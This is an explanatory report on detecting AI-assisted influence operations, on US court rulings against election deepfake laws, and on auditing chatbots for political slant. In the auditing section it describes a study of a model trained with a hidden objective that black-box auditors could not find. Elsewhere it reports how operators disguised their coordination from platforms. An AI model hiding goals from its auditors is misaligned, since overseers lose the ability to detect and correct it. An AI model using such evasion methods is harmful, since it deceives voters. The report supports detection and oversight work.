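Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the use of multiple accounts, controlled by the same person or group, to mislead others about who is behind them. Union members who all post the same slogan on the same morning are coordinated but authentic. A person posting alone under a pseudonym may be hiding her name, but she isn't coordinating with anyone.

Investigators first look for shared infrastructure. Anthropic found about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries but had fictitious journalists. All the sites ran on shared hosting behind a single deployment, and their domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Anthropic traced them to a French digital advertising agency. The sites' politics varied by audience, which suggests that the agency was working for paying clients.

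Timing also exposed the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

Account histories supplied further evidence. Most of the more than 250 X accounts that commented on the sites' articles were created in June and July 2025, when the sites also appeared. In other cases, the history contradicted the account's claimed identity. A Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been named "Farmtown5", and pages that posed as Argentine news outlets had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

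Text can also reveal an operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word that a German or English writer would be very unlikely to use.

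None of these signs proves much alone. Suppose that among groups of accounts pushing the same message, the odds that one operator secretly runs the group are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that matching creation dates are 10 times as common in secret networks as in genuine groups, synchronised posting is 20 times as common, and a shared private server is 100 times as common. If the three signs are independent, the odds become

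(1 / 1,000) × 10 × 20 × 100 = 20,

or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Without the server, the odds are only 1 to 5, or about 17%. These ratios are invented, and an inspector would have to measure them on known cases. Dates and timing aren't really independent either, because a scandal can make many genuine people open accounts and post at once. Multiplying the two then overstates the evidence.

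### When every post is different

The simplest way to find repeated text is to break each post into short runs of words and count how many runs two posts share, since copied posts share nearly all of them.

Accounts can post nearly identical text without coordinating, because people often copy posts they like. International Business Times UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis that found 605 copied or near-identical X posts spreading a false claim about Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, but no independent proof of coordination.

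Older bot farms depended on human labour, and their repetitive patterns made them detectable, according to The Regulatory Review. With an LLM, an operator can generate 1,000 versions of one accusation, each in the voice of a different citizen, and the versions may share hardly any phrases. Documents leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, described AI personas that profile their targets and adapt what they write in real time. The company had also compiled a dossier on 117 members of the US Congress.

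Software can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but it will also group together thousands of real people who share an opinion. An AI developer can do better by comparing public posts with its own model's output. OpenAI found exact matches this way for comments posted by accounts with no declared link to Rybar. It could still recognise articles after operators had removed the dashes they thought would mark the text as AI-written. The method works only if the operator used that developer's model and did not rewrite the text much.

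Recent research on AI-run persona networks therefore focuses more on behaviour. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, proposes that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination and, before elections, test their defences against simulated swarms of AI personas. It also suggests watermarks, ways to verify where content comes from, and an international observatory. A study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, which The Regulatory Review summarises, instead recommends making manipulation less profitable, for instance by requiring labels on automated accounts.

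Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues simulated an influence operation run by AI agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025). As the agents became better organised, they amplified one another more synchronously and their stories became more alike. Telling them which other agents shared their goal produced nearly as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote. Varied wording did not remove the pattern, which helps detection. But coordination is harder to prove, because there may be no order from a controller for an inspector to find.

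Real operators also know that platforms look for patterns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that planned backup accounts and kept its accounts' activity separate so that platforms would not notice coordination. The Malaysian platform ran ordinary-looking activity on new accounts before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. Some coordination is harder to disguise because the accounts eventually have to promote the same candidate or link to the same website. In the Chinese case, accounts from two apparently separate campaigns quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours, which helped OpenAI connect them.

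### The Breakout Scale and the AI companies' reports

Investigators rarely know how many people an operation influenced, so they often rate how far its content spread. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published the six-category Breakout Scale for this purpose at the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about US tariffs and technology (OpenAI) |
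| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or several communities on one platform | The 70 fake news sites and the Malaysian platform (Anthropic) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar, at the top of the category (OpenAI); the Burke Institute, at the bottom (OpenAI) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The Argentine cult campaign (OpenAI); a Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) |
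| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | "Dark Clark" (Bot Mutiny) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response, other concrete action or calls for violence | None in these reports |

The scale is useful for deciding which operation to investigate first, but it would make a poor legal threshold. Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, yet the operation stayed in category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content. The Argentine campaign reached category 4 because regional news sites ran some of its articles, even though its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. The rating also depends on other people's decisions, so an operator could move up a category because an editor was careless.

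Most of the operations the companies disclosed reached few people. The fake newsrooms published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most drew little visible reaction. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. A count of messages would therefore greatly overstate how many people the unit reached.

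In 2024 OpenAI rated none of its five case studies above category 2, but by October 2026 it had a category 5 case. Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that AI helped operators to write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. The higher rating doesn't establish that AI has solved it since, because "Dark Clark" relied heavily on people, and the operation in the Central African Republic broadcast through a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up in 2017. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

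The companies found some of these cases themselves and others through outside tips. Anthropic's systems flagged the Malaysian platform, and a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led the company to the radio operation. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on a network that planted articles in African news outlets. The articles carried the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin. Norwegian records contain no trace of his supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen, and his photograph appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

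An AI developer may catch people while they are still planning a campaign, but it generally can't track the content once they publish it, which is when platforms first see it. An inspector with records from both has a much better chance of connecting the accounts to whoever controls them.

The published cases are not a complete count, because the companies decide what to disclose and cannot report the operations they missed. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, but that figure includes scams and cyberattacks as well as influence operations.

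### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

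The operation seems to have needed few accounts. According to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, somebody created the account that posted the video in September, using a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. An inspector who counted only the original account and the bots would have found 16 posts. Text matching would have drawn far more attention to the 605 posts about the earlier rumour, although nobody had shown that those were coordinated.

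By the next morning, the claim had also reached chatbots. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention it.

The chatbots probably repeated the claim because there was little else to find. Researchers call it a data void when a new claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence chatbots or just benefited. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that US officials and researchers worry that foreign governments could groom chatbots on purpose.

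A count of posts doesn't include these answers, because they are private and come from accounts the operator doesn't control. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. That may be right, but nobody has published how many people asked chatbots about Talarico, so the only figure for the claim's reach is the video's 850,000 viewers. It seems clearer that an answer from Gemini has more authority than a stranger's post and can reach voters who never use X.

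Chatbots do not always fail in this way. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) adds that AI summaries above search results did worse. One question falsely assumed that Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June. Reporters had had weeks to correct that story by the time NPR published its results in late August, whereas the Talarico claim was less than a day old.

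Only Google and Microsoft could count how many users received the false answer. A rule could require developers to search their logs for a named claim when an election authority asks, and to report the number within a day. The count would measure how far the claim spread, but it would not make the developer or the chatbot part of the operation.

### What remains hard to see

Developers can't see the prompts of operators who run a model on their own machines. A Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI learned of the campaign only because of that request. The user's reports also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

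Closed messaging apps hide the text of messages from everyone but the sender and recipient, but some measurement is still possible. The WhatsApp app tracks forwarding, and since 2020 it has let people send a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. An AI system can get around this limit by writing a new message for each recipient, so nobody needs to forward anything. Inspectors would then depend on voters to share their chats.

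Investigators can sometimes prove that accounts work together without proving who runs them. Anthropic named the agency behind the 70 news sites but could not confirm which clients had commissioned the content. OpenAI could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel, who may have represented the Burke Institute, were connected to the operators in Russia. A platform can remove a network on such evidence, but an inspector needs more to fine a candidate, especially since a rival could set up crude fake accounts to make that candidate look guilty.

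Detection can also expose people who have good reasons to hide. In the United States, the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech, and a dissident abroad may be in danger if a platform demands her passport. Requiring all account holders to prove their identity would make hidden networks easier to find, but it would also create a record of who these people are. It is safer for an inspector to ask for identities only after finding several independent signs that one controller runs a group of accounts.

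Governments can also turn the enforcement system against the people they target. The Chinese user described filing thousands of reports against Hui Bo, a critic on X, and creating dozens of fake accounts in his name. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the cause. An inspector who receives thousands of complaints about one account should therefore check whether they are coordinated before acting on them.

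## Drafting within free-speech limits

A US court can strike down a ban on AI manipulation even if inspectors can enforce it accurately. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and political speech gets the strongest protection. Thirty-one states have laws that ban election deepfakes or require labels on them, according to WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*. Since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against the laws in California, Hawaii and Montana.

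### The tests US courts apply

A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on manipulating voters is content-based because it singles out speech about elections, unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume. A rule is also viewpoint-based if it favours one side, for instance by letting people praise a candidate but not criticise her. Some courts strike down viewpoint-based rules without further analysis.

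A content-based limit on political speech generally has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, which means that no measure that restricts less speech would work. Judges readily accept that protecting elections is a compelling interest, so most of the argument is about tailoring.

A rule can also fail because it is too vague for people to tell what it prohibits. Cautious speakers then keep quiet, and officials can choose whom to pursue. A ban on "manipulative" messages that didn't define the word would be easy to challenge on these grounds.

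The First Amendment protects many lies. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Lying about this was then a crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices applied strict scrutiny and thought the truth was a sufficient remedy, since the government could publish a list of medal holders. Two others preferred a milder test because the lie concerned an easily verifiable fact, but they also found the law too broad (Cohn, 2023, *Testimony of Ari Cohn*). Both groups accepted laws against lies that do a specific harm, such as fraud, perjury and posing as a government official. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

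The First Amendment also protects anonymous pamphlets. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name, but the Supreme Court ruled for her in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). She had written the leaflets herself and acted independently of any campaign, so the decision protects a citizen who posts under a pseudonym much more clearly than an operator who runs 5,000 invented citizens (case C).

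### Montana's altered photographs

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator in Montana, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In 2026 it mailed flyers that used altered photographs of candidates to mock how they had voted. Two showed candidates with pronoun badges and pride flags, and a third showed a candidate holding a petrol pump that poured out dollar bills, with the price given as an "Arm" and a "Leg". Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices under a 2025 law, SB 25.

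Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), describe SB 25 in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The law restricts AI-made media that show people saying or doing things that never happened. It applies in the 60 days before voting starts, if the maker intended to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". A label makes the media lawful, but the state dictates its wording, which includes an admission that the picture "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Candidates and parties can sue for up to $10,000 without proving loss, and penalties can rise to felony prosecution.

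The law exempts satire without defining it. On 20 August, the day before the hearing in Bartel's lawsuit, the commissioner declared that the flyers "fall squarely" within the exemption, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. Bartel had waited four months from the first complaint, dated 20 April, to learn that the flyers were legal, and the primary election was over.

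On 16 September Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops enforcement while the case continues. She found SB 25 both content-based and viewpoint-based, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Montana had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest. She blocked the law even though the words "or otherwise deceive a voter" might have covered flattering fakes as well as damaging ones.

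Watters protected only Bartel and his committee. She relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for everyone. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order allowed the advertising the committee had planned for the general election. Montana could still enforce SB 25 against every other campaign.

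### California, Hawaii and Minnesota

Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan", made a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her the "ultimate diversity hire". California then passed AB 2839, which banned altered media that looked authentic and were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Kohls challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and on 29 August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down all of it.

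Mendez found AB 2839 viewpoint-based because it did not restrict flattering fakes. He also rejected California's comparison with defamation and fraud. Defamation law compensates people who have suffered harm, and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, but AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost, which invited malicious lawsuits. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke", and the letters had to be so large that they would have filled the screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos.

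The judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But California lost because it could not show that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, would fail.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez blocked it in August 2025 under Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the First Amendment question. A state that wants to bind platforms therefore has to contend with Section 230 as well as the First Amendment.

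Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law on 30 January 2026, in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes. From February to November of each election year, the law banned unlabelled fakes that people spread "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. Park found this too broad, and also vague because speakers had to estimate the risk and officials could judge it according to their own biases. A ban on chatbots that are "likely to change votes" would invite the same vagueness objection, since a campaign would have to estimate its chatbot's effect in advance.

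Minnesota's 2023 law is still in force. It makes it a crime to spread deepfakes before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, and Kohls challenged it. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court let the state continue enforcing the law because Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that the court agreed she was entitled to sue. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so a drafter cannot assume that Minnesota's wording is safe. The social media company X has brought a separate challenge.

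These three rulings all came from trial judges in the same appellate region, the Ninth Circuit, and do not bind judges elsewhere. In July 2026, Monforton and Schulman could cite only the California and Hawaii rulings on whether a state may ban political deepfakes. But the three judges gave much the same reasons, which follow from Supreme Court decisions that apply nationwide.

### False claims about a candidate's record

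A ban on chatbots that misstate an opponent's recorded votes, as in case B's hospital story, would be easy to check but would probably fail on free-speech grounds in the United States.

In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for the Affordable Care Act, and the two sides disagreed about whether the Act paid for abortions. Driehaus complained under an Ohio law against knowing or reckless lies about candidates. A federal appeals court struck down that law in 2016, after other courts had struck down similar laws in Minnesota and Massachusetts.

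The hospital claim could lead to the same kind of dispute. If the opponent had voted for a budget and the hospital closed a year later for lack of money, the roll call would prove how she voted but not whether she "voted to close a hospital". Courts also worry that rivals will time complaints to do the most damage, because an official investigation makes news whether or not it finds anything. The complaints in Montana also came from the flyers' targets.

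A candidate can still sue for defamation if she can prove that the campaign knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Mendez suggested that California could rewrite its law so that only candidates actually harmed by unprotected lies could sue. That would be safer, but it would add little to existing law. A formal correction may be more useful, because a campaign that receives the roll call and leaves the hospital story in its chatbot's instructions can hardly claim it didn't know the story was false.

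### Rules on firmer ground

Lies about how to vote are the clearest case. In 2018 the Supreme Court accepted, in a footnote that did not decide the case, that a state can ban messages meant to deceive people about voting rules and procedures. Mendez also named the time, date, place and manner of voting as a subject that a narrower law could cover. In a 2024 case about robocalls, Michigan's Supreme Court similarly read a state law on voter intimidation to require that, when the offence consists only of speech, the speech be intentionally false, concern voting requirements or procedures, and aim to deter or influence a voter. A drafter could copy that test almost unchanged.

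The offence should be the false message itself. Cohn told senators in 2023 that a court had allowed the prosecution of Douglass Mackey, whose posts said people could vote by text message. But Mackey was charged with conspiracy, and in July 2025 an appeals court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

Free-speech law allows only some rules against impersonation. A state can punish someone who poses as an election official or pretends to collect money for a candidate. But a deepfake of a candidate also impersonates her, and the laws that failed were aimed at deepfakes. A privacy group that supported California conceded that AB 2839 went further than older laws against impersonating officials or using a person's likeness without permission.

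In 2010 the Supreme Court freed corporations to spend on election advertising, but in the same decision it upheld, by eight votes to one, the duty to disclose who paid. Sponsorship is therefore the best available basis for acting against fake citizens, provided that someone paid for them. Courts give more protection to those who only carry the message. In 2019, for example, an appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites.

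Rules on calling technology survive free-speech challenges if they apply regardless of the subject of the call. Political consultants asked the Supreme Court in 2020 to strike down the federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The Court kept the ban and removed only an exception for calls about government-backed debts. A year earlier, an appeals court had struck down a Montana law that restricted automated calls on listed subjects, including political campaigns. A state should therefore regulate artificial voices in all calls, even though a rule covering only political calls would look more modest.

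| Feature of the rule | Record in US courts | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Likely or intended harm to a candidate's reputation as the trigger | Failed in California, Hawaii and Montana | Consistent, but only in trial courts |
| Satire exempt only with a label, or exempt but undefined | Failed in California; did not save Montana's law | Protection for satire is settled; the wording of a safe exemption is not |
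| Compulsory labels on AI media | Failed in California and Hawaii | Large labels look doomed; small ones are uncertain |
| Ban on deliberate lies about when, where and how to vote | Supported by the Supreme Court's footnote and Michigan's ruling | Strong, though the Supreme Court has not ruled directly |
| Ban on posing as an official or a campaign's fundraiser | Consistent with *Alvarez* | Settled in principle; does not extend to every fake of a candidate |
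| Disclosure of who paid | Upheld by the Supreme Court | Settled for large advertisers; weaker for platforms and lone citizens |
| Consent for automated calls on any subject | Upheld by the Supreme Court | Settled, except for how far the federal ban covers AI voices |

North Dakota and California require campaign chatbots to carry short labels, which are less of a burden than a warning that fills the screen. A state defending such labels would still have to explain what they achieve, and in experiments, telling people they were talking to an AI did not make it less persuasive. The state would do better to argue that voters are entitled to know they are talking to an AI, whether or not it changes their minds.

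Requiring developers to disclose political slant, which case E seems to need, is riskier. In 2024 an appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as disinformation. Mendez quoted the court's view that even a pure transparency rule must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A state would do better to act against a developer that advertises a slanted assistant as neutral, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

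### Congress and the states

Senator Adam Schiff reintroduced the AI Ads Act on 30 July 2026. It would ban using AI to falsely claim to act for a candidate or party committee, including when asking for money. Current federal law on misrepresentation mostly binds candidates and their agents, and the bill would extend it to anyone who claims to act for a campaign. The bill lapses unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff has also proposed a bill that would make influencers disclose who paid for their posts, and that bill is more likely to survive in court.

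The AI Ads Act would also drop the requirement that a misrepresentation be "damaging" to the other campaign. Alex Sharpe of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told WSJ Free Expression that this requirement had helped keep the law tied to fraud. But California lost in court partly because its law punished only damaging fakes. Keeping the word risks viewpoint discrimination, but deleting it makes the law cover more speech. A drafter could avoid both problems by requiring a different harm, such as a donor losing money to an impostor.

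The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but its stated concerns include laws that compel AI developers to disclose information. This is another reason for caution about a duty to disclose slant. So far, the successful challenges to the deepfake laws have come from private plaintiffs such as Kohls and Bartel.

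### The European test

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a rule about political content is not presumed invalid, but the government must show that it has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some room for judgement. In 2013 it voted nine to eight to uphold the UK's ban on political advertising on television and radio, which a US court would almost certainly strike down. But European courts also limit rules against false statements. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) the Court found that Polish judges had violated a candidate's rights when they used a 24-hour election procedure to declare his claims to be lies and order him to apologise. France's constitutional court narrowed the country's 2018 law to manifest falsehoods. A European drafter can therefore prohibit more than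 an American one, but must give the accused a fair chance to defend what they said.

### Whether counter-speech is enough

Civil-liberties groups argue that no new ban is necessary. They say that candidates have every reason to answer false statements with true ones (counter-speech), which lets voters judge for themselves, and that fraud and defamation law already cover the worst cases. Cohn adds that deceptive editing is older than AI. In 2020, for example, Joe Biden's campaign was accused of editing a speech by Donald Trump to make him appear to call COVID-19 a hoax.

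In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) cites an analysis of 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. It found that half were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones mostly reached people who already agreed with their message. He accepts that the conclusion may need updating as the technology changes.

Courts have found this argument persuasive. In Hawaii, the state's expert testified that deepfakes are realistic, memorable and spread too fast for corrections to keep up. The challengers' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods, and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce their spread. The state did not deny that alternatives existed, but argued that they would be less effective. Judge Park held that the state had not proved this. A future legislature would need evidence that it had tried corrections and voter education and that they had failed.

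The Talarico video is a good test of the argument, because chatbots were repeating its false claim within a day. In the California case, Mendez had accepted evidence that another chatbot, Grok, could help flag misinformation on a large scale. Early voting had already begun, so some people may have voted before they saw a correction. A defamation suit would have taken much longer, and a Texas court could not have reached a covert Russian group as a defendant.

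But a ban has the same weakness, because Storm-1516 would ignore a Texas statute just as it would ignore a lawsuit. The statute would mostly bind people like Bartel, who put their names on their flyers. Hidden speakers are more a reason to trace accounts and payments and help platforms act quickly than a reason to prohibit more kinds of speech.

Counter-speech is harder against campaign chatbots than against billboards, because a rival cannot see, and so cannot answer, what a chatbot says in 10,000 private conversations. A rule requiring campaigns to publish their chatbots' instructions and approved claims would let opponents and reporters reply. Such a rule resembles the sponsorship disclosure that the Supreme Court has upheld, but it would require more than a name and an amount, and campaigns would probably object that it exposes their strategy.

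## Auditing AI developers and chatbots

An audit compares what a company says about its AI system with evidence that someone else has gathered. It is probably the only way to catch the secretly partisan assistant of case E, because no single answer reveals its slant. Even where a state can already act against a developer for advertising a slanted assistant as neutral, someone must first prove the slant.

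### The order of work

An auditor who begins by typing questions into a chatbot will end up with anecdotes. A usable audit goes in this order.

1. Fix the claim. Nobody can test "the assistant is neutral" as it stands. "The assistant does not recommend a party, even if the user asks three times" is testable, and so is "it criticises every party equally often".
2. Choose the access. A black-box audit tests a system from outside by sending it inputs and recording its answers. Company records show what happened in real conversations. Access to the model's internals lets the auditor look for habits that the answers don't reveal.
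3. Draw the sample. The auditor picks the questions before seeing any answers, in the languages and the wording that voters use.
4. Run the test. She uses fresh accounts and the same app as voters, because the version sold to programmers may behave differently. She asks each question several times and records the date, the model version and the full text.
5. Grade the answers. The graders should not know which party a simulated voter supports, and an AI judge needs checking against people first.
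6. Report the uncertainty, along with every refusal and failed run.
7. Repeat the test after each model update, with some questions that the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained the model to answer.

The result of an audit can depend on what the auditors have access to. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden, non-political objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, but auditors with only that access would face the same difficulty with an assistant trained to hide a political preference.

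### Voters who differ only in their politics

The simplest test for slant uses pairs of invented voters. For example, two 46-year-old nurses from the same town ask a chatbot for the main arguments about hospital funding, but one mentions voting for the left-wing party and the other for the right-wing party. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from the stated politics.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs and a grader records whether the assistant criticises each voter's own party. The assistant treats both voters alike in 900 pairs, criticises only the left-wing voter's party in 65, and criticises only the right-wing voter's party in 35. An even-handed assistant would split the 100 unequal pairs about 50 to 50, with a standard error of 5, so 65 is three standard errors above the expected number. This is strong evidence of a slant, but the slant is small, since the assistant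 criticises the left-wing voter's party only 3 percentage points more often than the right-wing voter's.

Voting advice needs a different comparison, because people with different views ought to get different answers. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. The authority used the policy statements in two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to invent voter profiles that each fitted one party, so it knew the right answer for each. It then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile.

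The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would be 3,000 for 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 in all. Both figures could be right if each voting aid supplied 1,500 profiles, but neither article says so. The conclusion holds either way, since even 1,500 answers give a standard error of only about 1.3 points.

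Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) tested chatbots' voting advice using equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties. The first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Perfect advice would have named one of those two parties 13% of the time. The Christian Democratic CDA and three smaller parties almost never came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly.

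The authority called this a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which one party on each side drew in the voters around it. A test that compared only left with right could have missed it. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of first choices at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%, which looks fairly balanced unless the centre is also examined. The auditor therefore has to compare every party with its own benchmark.

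The Dutch test did not measure how the advice affected voters. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots seldom ranked first, later won the most votes. There is also no sign that the developers intended the distortion. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model simply picks the safe-looking party on the user's side of the spectrum.

### A second benchmark, and a different conclusion

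Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used real people instead. They took 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash nothing but their positions on taxes, immigration and climate policy and how much they cared about each. For every voter they also scored each party's fit as

fit = −Σ (importance × distance between voter and party),

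where positions run from 1 to 11, importance from 1 to 5, and experts had placed the parties. A voter who gives climate policy an importance of 5 and stands 3 points from a party loses 15 points of fit on that issue.

Gemini recommended the best-fitting party to just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. But its recommendation was a better fit than the party they had voted for for a slim majority of voters, and a worse fit for just over 10% of voters. Voters with little education or little interest in politics gained most.

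The Dutch authority wants developers to stop their chatbots giving voting advice, but the German figures suggest that refusing would deprive the least informed voters of useful help. The findings are compatible, because the Dutch study compares the advice with the best possible answer and the German study compares it with what voters do on their own. Advice can easily fall short of the best answer and still improve on what voters do alone.

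The German formula, though, would not be a safe basis for punishing a developer. It covers three issues, and a party that did badly could argue that its voters care about other issues or that the experts had misjudged its positions. Parties' own answers to a voting aid would be harder to dispute as a benchmark.

### How much a clean result proves

If the auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no breach, she can say with 95% confidence that the true breach rate is below about 0.1%. This is because, at a breach rate of p, the chance of finding no breach is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3 / 3,000. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 breaches in 10 million political conversations.

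| Tests without a breach | True rate is below | Breaches still possible in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

A single breach in the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%, or 16,000 conversations.

This limit assumes that the 3,000 tests are independent. If they are 100 questions asked 30 times each, the repeats give the auditor less information than new questions would. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to only 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 190 independent tests, and the limit rises to roughly 1.5%, or 150,000 conversations.

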